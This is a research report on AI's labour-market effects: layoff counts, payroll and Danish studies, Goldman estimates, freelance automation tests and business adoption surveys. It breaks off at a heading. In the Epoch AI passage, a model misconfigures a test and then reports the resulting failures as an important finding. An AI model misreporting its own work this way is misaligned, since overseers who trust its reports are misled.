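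Challenger's categories suggest that at least some of this year's increase comes from relabeling cuts. *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) reports that employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2025 and another 20,219 to "technological updates", which included automation and possibly AI. In the first eight months of 2026, fewer than 1,400 cuts fell under the technological categories. Counting only the AI category, cuts from January through September rose almost sevenfold from 2025 to 2026. They still rose about threefold when technological updates are added to both years, so relabeling explains only part of the increase.

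Employers outside government announced about 89,000 fewer job cuts in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, even though cuts blamed on AI rose by about 106,000. Cuts for all other reasons therefore fell by roughly 195,000, or a third. Some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway and previously attributed to "restructuring" or "economic conditions". But retail and warehousing account for nearly half of the fall, and together they announced only 32,000 cuts this year, so relabeling can't explain most of the decline in those industries, where conditions improved.

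New York State requires employers to file a notice before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has asked whether automation or other new technology is one of the reasons. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies had filed, including Amazon, and none had ticked the box. A false statement to a state agency is riskier than a vague one to investors, so the filings are fairly good evidence that many companies did not regard AI as the direct cause of their cuts. They are weaker evidence about layoffs later in the spring, when the announcements peaked. Some companies may also have left the box blank to avoid attention.

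Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI does none of the work. In April, Andy Challenger said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. A software company that lays off 500 people to pay for computing power can truthfully blame AI, even if their work then goes to colleagues or stops.

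Layoffs to pay for AI matter for Goldman's forecast because they don't need to wait until AI can do the work. They could come during an investment boom and stop when the spending slows, whereas layoffs from automation would grow as the technology spreads. The software did not get worse between May and October, so the spring peak and autumn collapse look more like the result of budget decisions than of automation. But big companies tend to plan cuts in bunches, so the pattern is only suggestive.

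### Losses that no company announces

The counts also miss jobs that are lost to AI. If Carla's insurer lets her go without a press release, neither Goldman nor Challenger records the layoff. If she quits and the insurer never fills her post, there is no layoff to record. Goldman uses a separate model to estimate such losses, and in June it put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

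Klarna shows how large the gap can be. Its staff shrank by about 2,000 in two years, mainly through attrition, and much of the customer-service work its AI assistant took over had been done by outside contractors' employees. An American company that did the same could eliminate more than a third of its jobs without adding to the 208,000.

Companies can also leave AI out when they explain layoffs. They attributed 73,649 announced cuts to "restructuring" in the first eight months of 2026, and some of those companies were surely reorganizing around AI. In August, cuts attributed to AI fell to 3,462, while restructuring cuts rose to 16,173 from fewer than 3,000 in July. Part of that rise came from a single telecommunications company, so it is weak evidence that executives were relabeling AI layoffs. But they had reasons to be more careful by then, because AI was unpopular and AI layoffs were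 drawing bad press. Dong found that more than half of the technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, still mentioned AI and labor together when presenting their third-quarter results.

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives around the world on how AI had affected their headcount. They reported the results in the Harvard Business Review in January 2026. Some 60% of the executives said they had already cut staff in anticipation of what AI would do, and 29% said they were hiring fewer people for the same reason. Only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI that was already in use. Many may have counted small cuts that they would have made anyway, but inaccurate answers alone can't explain the gap between 60% and 2%.

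If those answers are roughly right, companies have made many AI layoffs so far because they expect future software to do the work. They will have to hire people back if the software falls short, as the Commonwealth Bank did with its 45 workers. If it works, they will already have made some of the cuts that Goldman expects after 2027, and will have fewer left to make.

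## Studies that follow workers and firms

Company announcements don't include the jobs that employers quietly stop filling. Several research teams have looked for those jobs in payroll records, résumés and government data by comparing workers and firms that AI is likely to affect with those it is less likely to affect. Most found that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but very few found more layoffs.

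### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known of these studies comes from Stanford University. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. Miners once took canaries underground because the birds reacted to poisonous gas before people did, and the economists think young workers may give a similar early warning about AI. They first published the study in August 2025 and updated it a year later with data through June 2026.

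They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, month by month from January 2021. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% combines these changes. If employment in the exposed groups had grown as fast as in the others, every 100 young workers there would have become 110. There are now 89, which is 19% fewer. About half of that gap comes from growth in the other groups, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of young people's exposed jobs have gone.

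Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample. The economists see no evidence of widespread displacement.

The shortfall is also small relative to the whole workforce. In November 2022, about 57% of the sample's workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups. If those jobs had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, the sample would have about 12% more workers of that age. But fewer than one in ten employees are that young, so the missing jobs equal only around 1% of the sample's workforce, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in national totals.

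The headline figures from different versions of the study make the trend look steeper than it is. The first version gave a decline of 13%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 16% in November 2025. Both figures were adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring, but the latest figure, 19%, is not. Without the adjustment, the gap was already 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months.

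The economists prefer the new measure because it needs no modeling choices. But they acknowledged in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the adjusted estimates became more sensitive to such choices after they improved their data processing. That weakens the study somewhat, because the adjustment accounted for the possibility that young people in exposed jobs simply work for firms that are doing badly.

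The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers quit or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, but hiring rates in the two groups have diverged. Young workers who already have exposed jobs seem no more likely to lose them than before, but those looking for such jobs are less likely to be hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention partly conflicting evidence from California, where researchers using unemployment claims found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

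How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask its AI model, Claude, to do a task for them or to help them with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task, and this link weakened steadily with age. Where people mostly used it for help, employment was flat or rising. One explanation the economists offer is that AI can more easily reproduce what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate knows, than what they learn on the job.

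The biggest weakness is that the ADP customers in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The economists therefore repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large survey by the Census Bureau. In that survey, young people's employment grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points less in the ADP data. The 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

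The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement. The finding looks fairly solid for white-collar industries, but applying the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs would be a mistake.

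### Why hiring fell so early

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) drew on the payroll study in a 2026 brief about hype and reality in the debate over AI and jobs. It also reported that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing makes it harder to blame AI, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and employers could hardly have reorganized their work around it by the end of that year.

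Government records show the same early start. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries state by state using records that link workers to their employers. In the most exposed fifth of industries, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Ten quarters later, employment of that age group was down 12%, mainly because firms had hired fewer of them, while it had held steady in less exposed industries. These records are a useful check on the ADP data, but they sort people by industry rather than occupation, so a young receptionist at a software company counts as just as exposed as a programmer there.

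Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover while the number of hires stays lower, because it is measured relative to employment. Suppose an industry employs 100 young people and hires 40 a year, a rate of 40%. If it later employs 88 and hires 35, the rate is back to about 40%, but there are fewer jobs and fewer openings.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested a reason for the early fall. They used LinkedIn résumés and job ads covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up less than 4% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

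Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment didn't show a similar change. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also gives a figure of about 9%, so the result doesn't just reflect a bad year for adopters. The economists also compared firms by the date of their first AI job ad and found that junior employment started to decline about two quarters later.

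The decline came from slower hiring, as in the payroll study. Junior workers at firms that adopted AI became less likely to leave than those at other firms. The adopters' ads for junior jobs also mentioned fewer tasks that AI can do, which suggests that employers were changing these jobs as well as reducing their number.

Hosseini and Lichtinger concede that a decline in early 2023 is surprisingly fast for automation. They think firms may have stopped hiring for work that they expected AI to take over soon, although their data can't test this directly. This explanation would fit what executives told Davenport and Srinivasan about cutting staff in anticipation of AI. Junior hiring should recover if those expectations turn out to be wrong, but if they are right, part of the displacement that Goldman expects after 2027 began in early 2023.

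A comparison of firms can't show what happened to employment overall. If adopters hired 1,000 fewer juniors and other firms hired all of those juniors instead, the difference between the two groups would grow by 2,000 even though total employment stayed the same. The definition of an adopter also excludes firms whose staff use AI without a specialist to organize it, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

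### Two Danish studies

Denmark has unusually good data because researchers there can link surveys about AI use to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form and that workers reported being more productive. But pay and hours had barely changed, whether the economists compared workers or workplaces, and they could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch.

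The work itself had changed more. Employers had added tasks such as overseeing AI, and some chatbot users had moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, another version of the paper, also reports no effect on early-career jobs or among the heaviest users. Total hours should have fallen if workplaces had laid off staff or left posts empty, so the study is good evidence against both in Denmark, at least until late 2024.

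In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), three economists at Denmark's central bank, used later data and got a different result. They used monthly wage records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023. These adopters tend to be larger than other firms and to employ more people in exposed occupations, so the economists compared each firm with its own earlier trend. After two years, adopters had fallen 6% further behind their earlier trends than other firms had, and by late 2025 the difference was 11%.

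The entire effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. They hired fewer people but did not lay off more workers. Employment in their AI-exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and wages didn't change. The bank found no clear effect on total employment in Denmark. Signe Krogstrup, one of its governors, took this to mean that people who might have joined these firms had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

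The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard measured effects about a year earlier, and a decline limited to small firms would be hard to see in an average across all workplaces. The central bank's 11% figure could also overstate AI's effect if small firms that were growing fast in 2022 were quicker to try AI, since those firms would probably have slowed down anyway.

The bank also found that Danish industries with high AI exposure have been losing jobs, but Bonin and colleagues could attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI. This is a reason for caution about the American studies, because someone who compared industries by exposure alone, as Tucker did, might have attributed all of the loss to AI.

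### National surveys

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the share of American workers in each occupation. Its researchers explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, they would expect fewer people to work in the jobs most at risk. The Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used. It found no visible connection between AI exposure and changes in employment or unemployment.

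The lab's later results were similar. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported that people in highly exposed occupations were neither changing jobs more often nor staying unemployed for longer. This is further evidence against a wave of layoffs, but it is a weak test of the hiring effect, because a shortfall of about 1% of workers, all under 26, would hardly change the national mix of occupations.

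In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) focused on new graduates, many of whom look for work in the summer. They used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates was no higher than in earlier summers, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking as unemployed raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

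This result is evidence against the idea that AI is leaving large numbers of graduates out of work. It doesn't contradict the payroll study, because graduates who settle for other work count as employed. The household survey also includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a moderate rise in their unemployment.

Johnston and Makridis found that sectors with more AI exposure gained jobs through 2024, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the payroll study's economists work. This too may be compatible with the payroll data, because total employment in a sector can rise while employment among its youngest workers falls.

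### Interest rates, overhiring and education

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists several that could explain the gap, including overhiring during the pandemic and suitability for remote work. Rising interest rates could also explain it, since they began to climb in March 2022, only months before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, from November 2022 to June 2026.

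| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to them include construction jobs, which have little AI exposure, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. But the economists' measure of sensitivity relies on pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt software companies or consultancies.

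Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior workers at firms that adopted AI respond differently to unexpected changes in interest rates. But Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025.

Overhiring is a more serious objection, because exposed occupations did boom during the pandemic. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The Stanford economists reply that the first 13 points of that fall had undone the boom by November 2022, so the decline should have stopped then if employers were just correcting their overhiring. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where overhiring was most notorious.

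That answer is good but perhaps incomplete. Workers hired in the boom may still hold the jobs that new graduates would otherwise get, especially now that so few people quit. A general hiring slowdown could also hit exposed occupations hardest because many require a degree, so more of their young workers are looking for a first job after 22. The economists reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree.

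Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts the gap by about half in the longer sample and by more than two-thirds in the shorter one, where the remainder is no longer statistically significant. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as what they missed during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are closer to the truth. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what they studied. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

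The evidence on remote work is mixed. Lambert and Schindler, using LinkedIn-type profiles and job ads, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens a lot after accounting for remote work. The Stanford economists followed their method as closely as they could with ADP data and found that the link remained. Fairlie and Wu found some connection between graduates' unemployment in 2026 and remote work. Managers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely meet.

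Together, these tests make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. None of them shows that AI has also caused layoffs.

### Goldman's estimate of jobs lost and gained

In April 2026, Elsie Peng estimated for Goldman Sachs that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. Her estimate covers workers of all ages. The 16,000 is net of about 9,000 jobs a month that AI added in occupations where it helps workers, which implies that it eliminated about 25,000 a month in occupations where it replaces them.

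Peng separated the two effects by combining Goldman's existing score for how easily AI could displace an occupation with an index from economists at the International Monetary Fund that measures how far AI can complement human workers. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI. But designers do less structured work and often have to visit the site, so AI is more likely to help them than replace them. Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors face the highest risk of being replaced. Judges and construction managers are among those AI is most likely to help.

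The Jevons paradox explains how AI can add jobs in the occupations it helps. If AI lets designers finish a project in half the time and they lower their prices, more people may hire a designer. Employment in design rises only if demand for projects more than doubles.

Peng's estimate measures the change in payrolls, so it doesn't show whether employers laid people off or hired fewer. It also doesn't fully account for hiring to build data centers, or for the extra demand for workers when AI raises productivity and incomes. She therefore thinks the true net job loss from AI was probably below 16,000. But her method has the same problem as the Stanford comparison, since an occupation that AI could replace may be shrinking for other reasons.

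Even a loss of 25,000 jobs a month is a quarter of the 100,000 a month that Goldman's ten-year forecast implies. The 25,000 also includes posts that employers never filled, which the displacement forecast leaves out. Either most of the effect is still to come, as Goldman expects, or the forecast is too high.

By August, Goldman's researchers had looked beyond the United States and found that job openings had grown more slowly in industries exposed to AI since the second half of 2022, particularly in Germany, Australia and the United States, PYMNTS reported. Employment in call centers was 39% below its earlier trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany. Employment was also well below trend in software publishing, advertising services and management consulting. Call centers are one of the clearest uses for AI, but companies in rich countries have also been moving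 this work abroad for decades, and a shortfall against trend doesn't show how much of the decline is due to each.

Goldman said in a late October memo that the effect had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins. In August, the bank had still described the range of affected industries as narrow. It is less clear whether total job losses have grown. Goldman's June estimate of 11,000 jobs a month was lower than Peng's, though it covered only the affected industries. Finance was among the industries that led October's rise in job openings.

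### What happens to displaced workers

Young people who never get an exposed job face different problems from older people who lose one, and Goldman has studied the second group using past waves of technology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, described an April study by Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, who used long-running government surveys of more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. Mei and Rindels identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980, then compared people who lost jobs in them with other displaced workers and with people who had never lost a job.

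Workers from the shrinking occupations took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and when they found one, their loss of real earnings was more than 3% larger. Over the ten years after losing a job, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and by 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Losing the job in a recession made these outcomes worse.

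This is mainly because many of them moved down to more routine work. Suppose Carla, the billing clerk in Ohio, spent ten years learning to settle disputes with hospitals. If her employer were the only insurer to fail, another might pay for that skill. But if AI now handles disputes at every insurer, she has to take a job where that skill is worth much less, like the scheduling job at the hospital.

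Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in cumulative earnings over the decade as other workers, because they changed occupations more easily and often moved into more analytical work. People who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their job had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of that advantage may be due to the kind of people who take courses rather than the courses themselves.

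Displacement still did lasting damage to workers who lost their jobs between the ages of 25 and 35. They accumulated less wealth, mostly because they bought homes later, and they were less likely to be married at any given age than people who had never been displaced.

Mei and Rindels concluded that new graduates may be better able to cope with AI than people fear. Their evidence supports this for graduates who lose a job, but the payroll studies suggest that the more common problem is not getting one. A 22-year-old who can't get hired as an analyst has no earlier salary to compare with and never counts as displaced. Being able to switch occupations should help this person too, but perhaps less if employers in several exposed occupations have stopped hiring beginners at the same time.

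## What AI can do and how far employers use it

Goldman expects AI to have a larger effect later, partly because employers have barely started to use it. This is plausible because recent tests suggest that AI can do much more paid work than employers give it. In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, the figure was 41.3%, while only about a quarter of US businesses were using AI at all.

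### Tests on paid work

The freelance projects belong to the Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

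An AI agent receives the written brief and the files that the freelancer worked from, and has to produce the finished work. Three people independently compare the result with what the freelancer delivered, and the majority decides whether the agent succeeded. The agent succeeds only if its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

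AI agents in October 2025 failed in basic ways. Evaluators rated 46% of their work as poor quality, and found missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

Scores have since risen quickly. The table's figures for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the four highest come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

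| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Some of the early rise came from better equipment. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI to criticize its drafts. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with much the same setup, so most of that difference probably came from the model. Fable 5 did have a bigger budget, up to $150 per project. Half of the freelancers' projects cost $200 or less, so the savings would sometimes have been modest.

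The index covers only self-contained projects. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear. Carla's billing job at the insurer would not qualify, because settling a dispute means calling a hospital, waiting for records and sometimes arguing. Most office jobs involve a lot of this kind of work. The index also leans toward design and media work, which few Americans do for a living, so a score of 41% doesn't mean that AI could take 41% of jobs.

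An employer also has to find out which 41% of the work is good. The evaluators needed only about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a real client would not have. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude, and catching this required opening the 3D file. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge rated GPT-5.5's success at 18%, compared with 6% from human judges.

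The index also understates what AI can do for an employer. An agent that gets a project nine-tenths right scores nothing, although a designer might finish the rest in an hour. A company using such agents could need fewer designers even if AI never completes a project alone.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work, which suggests that AI isn't simply replacing them. It also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies profit from that conclusion, and larger AI projects don't help freelancers, such as illustrators, who have lost their clients.

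In a smaller test that comes closer to an ordinary job, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

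The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, an error that someone who didn't check the setup might have published.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the standard for employees. Eleven tasks at one organization are weak evidence about the whole economy, and Epoch's staff were judging possible replacements for themselves. They also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which makes the remaining tasks harder on average. Epoch now partly automates those charts and is still hiring.

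### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau produces the best count of businesses that use AI. It sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and about 20,000 reply. The survey used to ask whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", but in November 2025 the bureau broadened this to "any of its business functions". Use under the broader wording rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half of businesses would be using AI by late 2029, though new technologies rarely spread at a steady rate.

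Goldman's October figure is similar. 赵 reported the bank's estimate that 23% of US establishments use AI in some of their regular work. The bank thinks even this figure overstates how much they have automated, because most haven't put AI into every process where it would fit.

Other measures are much higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census figures with one survey of workers and another of executives. The spending company Ramp tracks whether its customers pay for AI, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's index with a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks the Census figures down by size of business.

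| Who did the counting | Date | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | September–October 2026 | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Census Bureau | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | The same, with 250 or more employees | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | 56% |
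| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organization regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |

Most of the disagreement between estimates of AI use comes from counting different things. Suppose a town has nine shops with five workers each, none of which uses AI, and an insurer with 455 workers, 100 of whom use it. Then 10% of the town's businesses use AI, 20% of its workers use it, and 91% of its workers have an employer that uses it.

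In the United States, businesses with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers, according to Allen, while those with at least 250 make up fewer than 1% of firms and employ 56%. Large businesses use AI more. The share of workers at firms that use AI is therefore a better guide to layoffs than the share of firms, and Goldman's 23%, which counts firms, understates how widely AI is used.

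Even when weighted by employment, the survey results differ. Economists at the Census Bureau found that 32% of workers had an employer that used AI in the winter of 2025–26, compared with 78% in the survey of executives. Allen suggests that people who answer the Census survey may think only of substantial uses. Executives may also feel some pressure to report that their companies use AI.

Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, so its 56% is a better measure of the kind of company that uses Ramp than of businesses nationwide. The index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. McKinsey's 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and more than a third worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

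Most use is shallow. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by the Census economists Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), found that 57% of businesses that used AI did so in no more than three functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help with tasks, not to take them over.

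*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports from the same Census data that 64% of businesses that adopted AI changed nothing else to make use of it. In about a tenth of the businesses that had adopted AI, it had taken over tasks that employees used to do. Of that tenth, 7.1% said it had taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4% two years earlier. After accounting for the share of businesses that use AI, this amounts to roughly one US business in 700, so substitution is growing, but from a very small base.

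The gap between what AI can do in tests and how much businesses report using it in surveys is large, and it probably grew in 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in about a year, while the share of businesses using AI rose by less than half. This supports Goldman's view that much of AI's effect hasn't happened yet, but it doesn't show that the effect will be layoffs.

### What employers say about headcount

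The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% said AI had made no difference. The answers two years earlier were almost the same.

Tabarrok reads this as direct evidence that the great majority of businesses using AI have seen no effect on employment. That conclusion holds whether the percentages refer to businesses using AI or to all businesses, but less strongly in the second case. Only about a fifth of businesses used AI, so 2.0% of all businesses would be around one in ten of those using it.

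Bonney and colleagues found that staff cuts were more common at businesses that used AI in more functions and had invested more in adapting to it. Use by individual workers made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for those two factors. This is some of the better evidence for a delayed effect, because it suggests what might happen as other businesses come to use AI as extensively. But struggling companies may adopt AI widely because they already want to cut costs.

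Goldman found a similar but weaker pattern in its October note. Across service industries, higher AI use now goes with higher unemployment and slower employment growth, but only the link with unemployment is statistically significant.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, is more optimistic. Its *Empowering Small Business* (2026) concludes that AI use is leading to job growth at small businesses. That conclusion fits poorly with the Census answers, which were similar for businesses of every size, and with the Danish wage records, where small firms that adopted AI hired fewer people.

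Executives expect more change from AI than they have seen so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a small increase. Goldman's displacement forecast implies 2% to 3% over three years, but it counts everyone who loses a job, while the executives estimated the net change in employment.

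Finance chiefs expected cuts sooner. Duke University and the Federal Reserve banks of Richmond and Atlanta surveyed about 750 of them on how AI would change their companies' headcount in 2026. The average answer, published in March, was a 0.4% reduction, or roughly 500,000 jobs if applied to the whole country.

The highest figure is for entry-level jobs. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* cites a June 2026 survey by GMAC, the organization behind the GMAT business-school entrance exam, in which one in three employers had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring. The article doesn't give the number of employers or the wording of the question, so an employer that left one post empty may count the same as one that stopped hiring graduates. GMAC usually surveys companies that recruit at business schools. These companies are larger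 than most and hire for the kind of analytical work that AI does best. The result agrees with the payroll studies on the direction of the change, but we can't use it to estimate the size.

### Whether plans predict cuts

Employers' forecasts of job cuts have been too high so far. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in its region. Among service firms that used AI, 1% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, but 13% expected to do so in the next six. National layoffs fell over those next six months, which rules out a broad increase, though a regional one might not show in the national total.

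The finance chiefs' forecast that AI would eliminate 500,000 jobs in 2026 also looks too high. Challenger counted about 142,000 job cuts that companies had announced by the end of November and blamed on AI. That count leaves out unfilled posts, which the finance chiefs presumably included. Peng's estimate for Goldman includes them, but at 25,000 jobs a month it would come to only 300,000 in a year.

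By contrast, Davenport and Srinivasan found that many executives cut staff before AI could do the work. Both findings can be true if executives who expect a lot from AI make some cuts early and postpone others. Either way, executives' stated plans are weak evidence about the number of layoffs in a particular year.

Businesses have become better at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that checked businesses' expectations against their own answers half a year on. The forecasts from the third quarter of 2023 implied that AI use would rise by more than a quarter, but the actual rise was 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't reliably match what later happened in their industries.

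The near-term spread of AI is easier to forecast than its effect on jobs. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, the share using it was slightly above that range. Later figures may be harder to compare, because an executive order has required the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI since October 19.

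### Measured gains in productivity

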